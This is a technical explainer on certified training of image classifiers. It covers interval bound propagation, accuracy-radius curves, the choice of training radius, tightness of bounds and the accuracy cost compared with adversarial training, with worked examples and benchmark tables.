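# Choosing the training radius for certified training, and the accuracy-radius curves that result

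## Certified accuracy as a function of the perturbation radius

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a computer can prove that no change to an input, up to a stated size, alters the predicted class. It grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered by a small amount to make a classifier get them wrong. Ordinary training leaves networks highly vulnerable to such changes. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 16.66% of the test images, and 87.24% when an attack changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range.

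Training on attacked images makes a network much more robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail too, which is why researchers are interested in proofs of robustness. Gowal and colleagues give an example using an image of an eight from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They ran a standard gradient-based attack for 200 steps from ten random starting points, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The network still classified the image as an eight, but an exhaustive solver then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

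### From a ball of images to a curve

Most of this literature scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and measures the size of a change to an image by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation ball of radius r around an image x is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r, and r is the perturbation radius (papers usually write ε). This ball is a box because each value can change independently of the others. At radius 8/255, for example, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can increase or decrease by up to 8/255.

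A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. A robustness certificate at radius r, for an image x with correct label y, is a proof that the logit of y stays above every other logit throughout the ball of radius r around x. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe a network by its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier, the program that searches for the proof, finds a certificate, and verified error is one minus that share. The test radius is the radius at which certified accuracy is computed and reported. The training radius is the final value of the radius in the training loss, and it can differ from the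 test radius.

Certified accuracy therefore means little until someone names the test radius, and it is natural to let that radius vary. Give each test image a certified radius R, the largest radius at which the verifier succeeds, and set R = 0 if the network misclassifies the image. The accuracy-radius curve of the network over n test images is

C(r) = (1/n) × the number of images that the network classifies correctly and for which R ≥ r.

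*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same definition. The requirement "classifies correctly" changes C(r) only at r = 0, where it excludes misclassified images, which have R = 0, so C(0) is clean accuracy.

The curve never rises as r grows. A smaller ball around an image lies inside any larger ball around the same image, so a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one. This holds even if the verifier times out at a small radius after succeeding at a larger one, provided the image is counted as certified at the small radius on the basis of the larger proof.

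The area under the curve also has a meaning. A single correctly classified image contributes 1/n to the height of the curve from r = 0 up to r = R and nothing beyond, which is a strip of area R/n. A misclassified image contributes no area. Adding the strips gives

∫ C(r) dr = (1/n) × the sum of all the R,

and the right-hand side is the average certified radius (ACR). Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, point out this identity, and their figures allow a rough check. They work with randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and measures changes by Euclidean length. One CIFAR-10 classifier in their comparison has certified accuracy of 75%, 60%, 43%, 26% and 0% at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Straight lines through those points enclose an area of 0.416, and the ACR they report for it is 0.416. (The agreement is partly luck: for the two other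 classifiers at the same noise level the straight lines fall about 0.02 short.) The average is convenient for ranking classifiers whose curves cross, though Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should give it up.

Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of three sizes at four radii each and plotted the curves of all twelve together, for test radii from 0 to 0.45. For each size, they drew a bold line through the best result at each radius. An upper envelope like this is an accuracy-radius frontier, and no single network has to match it at every radius.

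### Interval bound propagation

Certifying an image requires reasoning about infinitely many inputs at once. Of the methods in common use, interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation. It bounds each layer's possible outputs with a box, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP and two minutes for a method with more elaborate bounds.

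The input box has centre μ = x and half-width δ = r in every coordinate. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the centre goes through as any input would, and the half-width goes through the absolute values of the weights:

μ′ = Wμ + b,  δ′ = |W|δ.

The absolute values are needed because a negative weight reverses an interval without narrowing it. Adding and subtracting δ′ gives an upper and a lower bound on each unit. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, usually comes next. Because it never decreases, applying it to the lower and upper bounds gives bounds on its output, which determine the new centre and half-width for the next layer.

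IBP computes a lower and an upper bound on every logit. The worst case combines the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all other classes. If the correct class still has the largest logit, the prediction is certified.

A network small enough to do by hand has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

- hidden units: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- logits: z_A = h₁ − h₂ and z_B = h₂ + 0.2

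For the input (0.5, 0.4), whose correct class is A, the hidden values are 0.9 and 0.1 and the logits are 0.8 and 0.3, so the network classifies it correctly by a margin of 0.5. The calculations below repeat this computation with boxes at two radii.

| Step | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of both sums before the ReLU | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bounds on x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
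| Bounds on x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Bounds on h₂, after the ReLU | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Bounds on z_A | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Bounds on z_B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Worst-case logits (A, B) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Certificate for A | holds | fails |

The lower bound on z_A and the upper bound on z_B meet at a radius of about 0.083, which is the certified radius IBP gives for this input.

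Yet the network is robust at radius 0.1. The failed bound combines h₁ = 0.7, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with h₂ = 0.3, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and no input can satisfy both. IBP loses precision because a box keeps a range for each unit but discards how the units depend on each other, and it loses more with each layer. The worst input at radius 0.1 is (0.6, 0.3), where A's score is still higher, 0.6 to 0.5. The prediction first changes just beyond radius 0.125.

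For training, one puts the worst-case logits into the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct logit is well ahead. In the example the loss is 0.47 on the plain logits, 0.60 on the worst-case logits at radius 0.05 and 0.74 at radius 0.1. Gradient descent on this quantity pushes the weights towards values for which the boxes stay narrow and the correct class stays ahead. Gowal and colleagues mix it with the ordinary loss:

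L = κ · (loss on the plain logits) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits at radius r).

Here κ is the weight on the clean loss. At r = 0 the two terms are equal and the formula reduces to ordinary training. For fixed network weights, increasing r never lowers the second term. In practice r starts at zero and grows during a ramp-up phase. The loss is still used. *BernBRS* (November 2026), a paper on a quite different kind of network, trains one of its image classifiers with cross-entropy on IBP's worst-case logits.

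### How the verifier shapes the curve

IBP is an incomplete verifier. When it certifies an input, the certificate is sound, but when it fails, the input may still be robust. Other incomplete verifiers, such as CROWN, enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, which keeps some of the dependencies that a box discards but takes more computation. A complete verifier settles every case given enough time, but it can be slow because the exact problem is NP-hard, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* when describing branch and bound, the usual method.

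Branch and bound divides a case it cannot decide into easier ones, typically by treating a ReLU's positive and negative sides separately. In the small network above, one split is enough. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, A's lead over B is exactly 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.2, which is at least 0.1 everywhere in the ball of radius 0.1. Where x₁ < x₂, it is x₁ + x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.5. This proves that A stays ahead of B throughout the ball, which IBP could not prove. A real network has thousands of ReLUs, and the number of cases can double with each split.

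The measured curve therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. Gowal and colleagues verified their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks with interval bounds and with an exact solver. At radius 2/255, verified error was 55.88% with interval bounds and 49.98% with the solver; at 8/255, it was 68.44% and 67.96%. Interval bounds thus understated certified accuracy by almost six points at the smaller radius and about half a point at the larger one. The gap is smaller at the larger radius because training there penalizes wide interval bounds more strongly, which produces a network for which those bounds are tighter.

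The effect is much larger for networks whose training relied less on IBP. De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with MTL-IBP, a weighted sum of the loss on attacked images and the IBP loss. At 2/255, where the IBP loss had a weight of only 0.004, the network's certified accuracy was 63.24% by branch and bound, 51.35% by the better of CROWN and IBP, and 0.00% by IBP alone. At 8/255, with a weight of 0.5, the three figures were 35.44%, 34.64% and 34.64%. At 2/255, the older network of Gowal and colleagues has a higher certified accuracy than the MTL-IBP network under interval bounds (44.12% against 0.00%) but a lower one under complete verification (50.02% against 63.24%).

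In practice, even a complete verifier works under a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image, then tried a faster relaxation, and counted any image still undecided as a failure. For one small MNIST network, this left 3 of 10,000 images undecided at radius 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3. The possible error is at most 0.58 percentage points, but it grows with the radius, so it can make the curve look slightly steeper than it is.

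Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an image that an attack breaks is not robust. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that retrains the main methods under common conditions, reports both figures. Its MTL-IBP network at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an accuracy under attack of 67.69%, so the true value lies between them. For a network trained only on attacked images, the interval is nearly useless. Its accuracy under attack was 72.41%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. That network may well be more robust than the certified one, but nobody can prove it with an acceptable amount of computation.

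### The customary radii

Complete verification takes so long that most papers report certified accuracy at a few agreed test radii instead of tracing whole curves. These radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. Kaulen and colleagues, who still used these radii in 2026, spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at one radius on CIFAR-10. Limiting verification to 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000 would have cut this to 208 hours without changing the ranking of configurations.

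| Dataset | Test radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, MTL-IBP | Certified accuracy, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.18% | 98.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.74% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

The radii are not comparable across datasets. A perturbation of 0.3 on MNIST is nearly ten times as large as 8/255 but reduces accuracy far less, because the digits are close to pure black and white.

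Each row describes a different network, trained for its own test radius, and gives its certified accuracy at radius zero and at the test radius. The table omits the rest of the curve and doesn't show how a different training radius would have changed it. This leaves open which radius the training loss should use for a given test radius, how to increase the radius from zero to that value during training, and how to report the results, since one network at one radius shows little of the accuracy that was possible.

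## Why a larger training radius lowers clean accuracy and extends certified accuracy

Raising the training radius usually lowers clean accuracy and makes accuracy fall more slowly as the radius grows, for two reasons. First, some features that separate the classes are so weak that a perturbation of the chosen size can erase them, so a classifier trained for that size can't rely on them. Second, deep networks lose further accuracy because certified training must also keep the verifier's bounds narrow. For a linear classifier on Gaussian data, only the first reason applies, and the accuracy-radius curves have exact formulas.

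### A model with an exact solution

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and feature i of the input x is yμᵢ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Every μᵢ is zero or positive, and a feature with a larger μᵢ predicts the label better. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of weights.

The prediction is correct when y(w·x) is positive. An adversary who may move each feature by up to r can lower this quantity by r|wᵢ| through feature i, and so by r‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Without the adversary, y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of w. The accuracy at radius r is therefore

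C(r) = Φ( (w·μ − r‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. IBP gives w·x a half-width of exactly r‖w‖₁, which the adversary can attain, so C(r) is the certified accuracy as well as the true robust accuracy. Loose bounds play no part in what follows.

The best weights for a training radius e maximize (w·μ − e‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂. Since no mean is negative, a negative weight can only hurt. With non-negative weights the numerator is the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − e), so any feature whose mean is below e should get weight zero. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the ratio is largest when wᵢ is proportional to μᵢ − e. The solution, up to a common scale, is

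wᵢ = max(μᵢ − e, 0).

This operation on the means is called soft-thresholding. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) identifies it as the optimal linear rule against ℓ∞ perturbations. No nonlinear classifier does better here, because an adversary can always move each feature towards zero by e, or by μᵢ if that is less, which turns the problem into ordinary classification with means max(μᵢ − e, 0). The soft-thresholded classifier is the best ordinary classifier for those shifted data. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves this correspondence for more general Gaussian data.

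Suppose one feature has mean 1 and 100 others each have mean 0.1. The 100 weak features together carry as much information as the strong one, because the squared means add up to 1 in both cases.

| Training radius | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at r = 0.05 | Accuracy at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | **92.1%** | 84.7% | 73.8% |
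| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 91.2% | **85.8%** | 78.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 84.1% | 82.9% | **81.6%** |

With ordinary training, the weak features supply half of w·μ but ten elevenths of ‖w‖₁, which determines how much an adversary can reduce the margin at a given radius. Training at radius 0.05 halves their weights, which lowers clean accuracy by one point and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.1 by five points. Training at radius 0.1 reduces their weights to zero and lowers clean accuracy by eight points.

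### Crossing curves and their envelope

The quantity inside Φ is a straight line in r. It starts at w·μ/‖w‖₂ and falls with slope ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The three classifiers have the lines 1.414 − 7.78r, 1.351 − 5.54r and 1 − r, so the ones that start higher also fall faster. The curves for training radii 0 and 0.1 cross where

(2 − 11r)/√2 = 1 − r,

which gives r ≈ 0.061. Both classifiers have an accuracy of 82.6% there, while the one trained at 0.05 has 84.4%. That middle classifier is the best of the three for test radii between about 0.028 and 0.077.

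Each training radius wins at its own test radius, because soft-thresholding by e is by construction the best choice at radius e. With every training radius allowed, the accuracy-radius frontier is

Φ( √((1 − r)² + 100 · max(0.1 − r, 0)²) ).

Below r = 0.1, each classifier's curve touches this frontier at only one point, so no single classifier can match the frontier at every radius in this range. Beyond 0.1, only the strong feature is left, and training at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 produces the same classifier up to scale. A larger training radius lowers clean accuracy only if it changes the relative weights of the features.

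That condition also determines when there is no trade-off. If all the non-zero means are equal, subtracting e from each rescales w without changing its direction, so one classifier is best at every radius up to the common mean. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives such a condition for Gaussian data and describes the symmetry it requires as unimaginable in practice. With one group of strong features and one of weak features, a radius between the two means is enough to reduce every weak feature's weight to zero, as *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) shows for classes of unequal size.

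The trade-off also depends on the norm. An adversary with a Euclidean budget of r can lower y(w·x) by r‖w‖₂, so the accuracy becomes Φ(w·μ/‖w‖₂ − r). All the lines now have the same slope and never cross, so w = μ is best at every radius. Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier does better at any radius when the two classes are equally common, and that a trade-off returns when one class is more common. They also stress that the trade-off in their Gaussian setting comes from the data distribution, so more training data, more computation or a richer family of classifiers would not remove it.

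### The price of a weight in a deep network

The linear model's worst-case score, y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁, is the ordinary score minus an ℓ1 penalty with coefficient r. The lasso, a regression method, uses the same penalty to set small coefficients exactly to zero. In a deep network, IBP multiplies the half-widths by the absolute weights at every layer, so if all the ReLUs stay active, the half-widths at the output are r times a product of absolute weight matrices. Each weight therefore widens the bound in proportion to r. A weight improves the worst-case score only if it adds more to the lead of the correct class than to the width of the bound, and fewer weights do so as r grows.

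This pressure does more than shrink all the weights. Certified accuracy improves when the lead grows relative to the widths, and that requires the network to drop some connections and keep others. Halving the last layer's weights and biases halves both the lead and the widths, so every certificate stays the same. The halving still lowers the loss on images that IBP fails to certify, because cross-entropy penalizes a large negative worst-case lead, and a larger radius means more such images early in training.

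The filters that Gowal and colleagues display are consistent with this. In their small MNIST network trained at radius 0.1, the first-layer filters are extremely sparse compared with those of an ordinary network, and their CIFAR-10 networks trained at 2/255 also have sparse filters. They conclude that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, so larger networks are often preferable. However, their pictures cover only one radius per dataset, so they don't show how sparsity changes with the radius.

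The number of inactive units is a poor measure of how much accuracy a network loses when trained at a given radius. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues measured the share of units with non-zero output on clean MNIST images, which is 43% after ordinary training. At radius 0.1, two of the newer certified methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, leave fewer units active than plain IBP but are more accurate. Both also keep more units active at 0.3 than at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, no certified method kept more units active at the larger radius than at the smaller one.

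### Radius and tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces a better measure, tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains all reachable outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. Tightness is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when its bounds are very loose.

For two linear layers and input half-width r, the smallest box has half-widths |W₂W₁|r and the IBP box has half-widths |W₂||W₁|r. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel. In the two-input network from the previous section, A's lead over B near the input (0.5, 0.4) is h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.2. The input x₁ affects this lead by +1 through h₁ and by −2 through h₂, a net effect of −1, while x₂ contributes +1 and +2, a net effect of +3. The true half-width is (1 + 3)r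 = 4r, but IBP computes (3 + 3)r = 6r. Tightness is 2/3, which is also the ratio of the radius IBP could certify, 0.083, to the true one, 0.125.

The radius cancels in this ratio, so testing a fixed linear network at a larger radius does not change its tightness. The training radius matters because it changes which weights the network learns. For IBP to be exact, every path from a given input to a given output must contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that for two layers without zero weights that map d inputs to d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs of the overall map can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d is 10. A network under this constraint can represent far fewer functions, which lowers its clean accuracy.

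Random weights start far from the condition. Two linear layers with 500 hidden units between them have a tightness of about 0.056 at initialization, and it falls exponentially with depth. Training at a non-zero radius raises it. For deep linear networks, and under some assumptions about how the weights affect the two widths, the same study proves that gradient steps on the part of the IBP loss due to the radius do not lower tightness, to first order. Its measurements on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network follow the same direction:

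| Radius | Training method | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial training | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

SABR propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole perturbation ball. At a radius of 2/255, its bounds are much looser than IBP's, but its clean and certified accuracy are both higher. Certified robustness therefore doesn't require tight bounds, at least if a stronger verifier checks the network after training. At 8/255, SABR's bounds are almost as tight as IBP's, and its advantage in certified accuracy nearly disappears.

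In a finer sweep, with a three-layer network and radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, the change came somewhere between 0.005 and 0.01, or roughly 1.3/255 and 2.6/255. Below that range, the constraint that produces tight bounds lowered both certified and clean accuracy. Above it, tighter bounds made enough additional images certifiable to outweigh the loss of accuracy. The later results in *CTBENCH* are partly consistent with this. At the small radii, the methods with the loosest bounds had the highest certified accuracy, but at the large radii Mao and colleagues found no clear ordering.

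### The MNIST sweep

The Gaussian model predicts that the accuracy-radius curves for different training radii cross. Testing this requires certifying the same trained network at several radii, and few published tables report such results. Gowal and colleagues ran the fullest sweep, with twelve MNIST networks trained at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, but they show the curves only in a plot. Their table lists only the best network at each of four test radii.

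Even so, one can recover parts of two curves. The large network trained at 0.4 has a clean accuracy of 98.34% and certified accuracies of 95.52%, 91.95% and 85.12% at radii 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It has the highest certified accuracy at all three radii. At 0.1, a medium network trained at 0.2 has the highest certified accuracy, 97.77%, and its clean accuracy is 98.94%. The medium network is therefore better at 0.1 and the large network is better at 0.2, so their curves cross between those radii.

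The two networks differ in size as well as in training radius, so the crossing might owe something to size. Results for each size separately remove that doubt:

| Network size | Clean error of the network best at 0.1 | Its verified error at 0.1 | Clean error of the network best at 0.3 | Its verified error at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.39% | 2.97% | 4.59% | 10.25% |
| Medium | 1.06% | 2.23% | 2.70% | 9.74% |
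| Large | 1.07% | 2.32% | 1.66% | 8.05% |

At every size, the network that is best at 0.3 has a higher clean error than the network that is best at 0.1, so their curves must cross. The difference in clean error shrinks as the networks get larger, from 3.2 points for the small size to 1.6 for the medium and 0.6 for the large, as one would expect if most of the increase on MNIST comes from limited capacity.

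In the Gaussian model, each training radius is the best one for its own test radius, but in the sweep, training at 0.2 is best for tests at 0.1, and training at 0.4 is best for tests at 0.2 and 0.3. Training on MNIST at a radius above the test radius has become common. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) uses 0.2 for tests at 0.1 and 0.4 for tests at 0.3. The Gaussian model assumes that the true means are known, whereas a real network learns from a finite sample and can overfit.

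### CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255

Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy far more on natural photographs than on MNIST. The large CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has a clean error of 16.66% with ordinary training, 29.84% when trained for 2/255 and 50.51% when trained for 8/255. (The radius in the loss was 10% above these values.) Using a larger network reduces this drop in accuracy much less than it does on MNIST. Going from 2/255 to 8/255 adds 22.1 points of clean error for their small network, 21.0 for the medium one and 20.7 for the large one.

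Nobody needs to run a verifier to see that the network trained for 8/255 is the worse choice at 2/255. Its clean accuracy is 49.49%, and an accuracy-radius curve never rises, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 is at most 49.49%. The network trained for 2/255 has 50.02% there. With newer methods the same argument has much more room. These are results from *CTBENCH*:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, trained for 2/255 | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Clean accuracy, trained for 8/255 | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
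|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

In each row, the network trained for 8/255 has a clean accuracy 7 to 11 points below the certified accuracy at 2/255 of the network trained for 2/255. The same is true of the other three certified methods in the benchmark. The network trained for the smaller radius is therefore ahead at every test radius from 0 to 2/255. Neither this benchmark's main table nor that of Gowal and colleagues includes certified accuracy at 8/255 for a network trained for 2/255, so the tables do not show where the curves cross or how far the network trained for the smaller radius falls behind.

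### The gap to adversarial training

Adversarial training also uses a radius, but it trains on attacked images and computes no bounds. Comparing it with certified training at the same radius roughly separates the accuracy lost to robustness itself from the accuracy lost to the need for a proof. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) made this comparison over a range of radii in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. They measured robust error with a strong set of attacks, so images that are robust but hard to certify do not count as errors.

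Their main experiments on the radius use perturbations of bounded Euclidean length and a certified method called COAP, which encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines. A ReLU is unstable when the bounds on its input allow both positive and negative values, as they did for h₂ in the small network once the radius exceeded 0.05. On CIFAR-10, COAP's robust error exceeded that of adversarial training by 1.6 percentage points at radius 9/255, 7.0 at 18/255, 14.9 at 36/255 and 24.4 at 72/255. The gap also grew steadily with the radius on an artificial problem in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres in ten dimensions.

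For ℓ∞ perturbations, the answer depends on the certified method. The next table gives robust errors under attack for adversarial training, COAP, and FAST-IBP (the improved IBP method from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*).

| Dataset | Radius | Adversarial training | COAP | FAST-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
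| MNIST | 0.3 | 9.5% | 22.4% | 5.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 32.1% | 80.6% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.8% | 42.7% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 50.6% | 60.9% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 69.8% | 77.5% | 67.5% |

COAP falls far behind on MNIST as the radius grows, and at 0.4 its training practically fails, with a clean error of 73.7%. FAST-IBP, by contrast, is ahead of adversarial training at every MNIST radius, by a margin that grows with the radius. On CIFAR-10 it trails by almost ten points at 2/255 but leads by two at 8/255. That lead depends partly on which form of adversarial training is used for comparison. In *CTBENCH*, the best certified method at 8/255 has an accuracy under attack of 36.11%, just above the 35.93% of standard adversarial training but well below the 42.48% of a stronger variant called EDAC.

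De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that the gap grows for COAP because of unstable ReLUs. Linear bounds are exact for a stable ReLU but loose for an unstable one, and in their experiments the number of unstable ReLUs during training rose with the radius. They concede that nobody can change this number while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence is correlational. Unstable ReLUs would also explain little about IBP, whose boxes lose precision even when every ReLU is stable, as the tightness calculation above shows.

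Certified training loses more clean accuracy as the radius grows, both because the network can't rely on faint features that the perturbation could erase and because its bounds must be tight enough for a proof. On MNIST, the clean error of adversarial training stays at 0.8% from radius 0.1 to 0.4, while that of FAST-IBP rises from 0.9% to 2.4%. Faint features evidently matter little for telling digits apart, so nearly all of the small loss there comes from the bounds. On CIFAR-10, both causes matter. The *CTBENCH* network has a clean accuracy of 91.27% with ordinary training, 78.71% with adversarial training at 8/255 and 48.51% with IBP at 8/255. Adversarial training thus loses about 13 points and IBP about 43, although their accuracies under attack are almost the same, at 35.93% and 35.48%. This suggests that about 30 of the 43 points are lost to making the bounds tight enough for a proof,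 though the split is approximate because neither network is the most robust one possible.

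## What the data say about which radii are attainable

Researchers choose a training radius after choosing the test radius at which the network should be robust, and most take the test radius from earlier papers. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, know of no paper that gives reasons for the customary radii. The CIFAR-10 radii are multiples of 1/255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. This explains the unit but not the choice of 8/255. The data can at least rule out some radii, because no classifier can be robust around two inputs of different classes that are too close together for the chosen radius.

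### Five points on a line

If two inputs with different labels are at most 2r apart, no classifier can be robust at radius r on both. The point halfway between them is within r of each, and any class the classifier assigns to that point is wrong for at least one of the two inputs.

In an example with five inputs and a single feature, such as brightness, class A has inputs at 0.1 and 0.4, and class B has inputs at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. The inputs at 0.1 and 0.2 conflict from radius 0.05 upwards, those at 0.2 and 0.4 from 0.1, and those at 0.4 and 0.7 from 0.15. The best possible accuracy at a given radius depends on the fewest inputs a classifier must give up to remove every conflict. At 0.05 it must give up one. One is still enough at 0.1, because giving up the input at 0.2 removes both conflicts. At 0.15 it must give up two, because the pair 0.1 and 0.2 and the pair 0.4 and 0.7 share no input.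 The best accuracy never falls below 60%, since a classifier that always answers B is right on three of the five inputs at any radius.

| Classifier | r below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.45 | above 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all five, switching class at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.55 | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| A below 0.55, B above | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Always B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
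| Best possible | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The last row is the accuracy-radius frontier over all possible classifiers, a step function that drops at radii 0.05 and 0.15. As in the Gaussian model, no single classifier matches the frontier at every radius.

### How far apart the classes are

Risse and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, using 10,000 images from most datasets and excluding duplicates and corrupted images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did the same for whole training sets, which usually contain closer pairs. The first conflict appears when the radius reaches half the smallest distance.

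| Dataset | Radius in use | Smallest distance, Risse and colleagues | Smallest distance, Yang and colleagues | First conflict at radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 0.36 | – | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 8/255 | 0.27 | 0.212 | 27/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 0.27 | – | 34/255 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | – | 0.094 | 12/255 |
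| German Traffic Signs | 4/255 | 0.07 | – | 9/255 |

Every training radius in use is smaller than the radius at which the perturbation balls of two differently labeled images first meet. On CIFAR-10, they first meet at about 0.125. Risse and colleagues say a classifier must trade accuracy for robustness at about 0.25, but that is the distance at which one image can be turned into another, which is twice the radius at which the balls meet. The SVHN figure leaves out three training examples, including an image that occurs twice with different labels, so any classifier must get one of the two copies wrong even at radius zero.

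Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly robust at radius r. A correctly labelled input starts at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. Moving it by r changes each distance by at most r, so its own class is still at most r away and every other class is at least r away. A tie is possible only if both distances are exactly r. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on these datasets and that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods. The result differs for the Gaussian model because its classes overlap, with some inputs of each class arbitrarily close to the other.

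The weakness of this argument is that the classifier in the proof needs the distance to the whole class, including images that nobody has collected. A rule built from the training images alone can misclassify new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) demonstrates this difficulty with a family of artificial datasets. The sign of one coordinate always equals the label, so a learner easily finds a linear classifier with perfect test accuracy. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but it depends on an arbitrary binary function of the other coordinates, and a learner cannot infer that function's value at new points from the points it has seen. A robust classifier can therefore exist even when no realistic amount of data is enough to learn it.

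Separation is also a poor guide to difficulty. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 is about 80% of the radius at which the first conflict occurs, and certified training still reaches 93.90% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 2/255 is only 7% of the corresponding radius, yet certified accuracy is only about 64%.

### Lower bounds from matching

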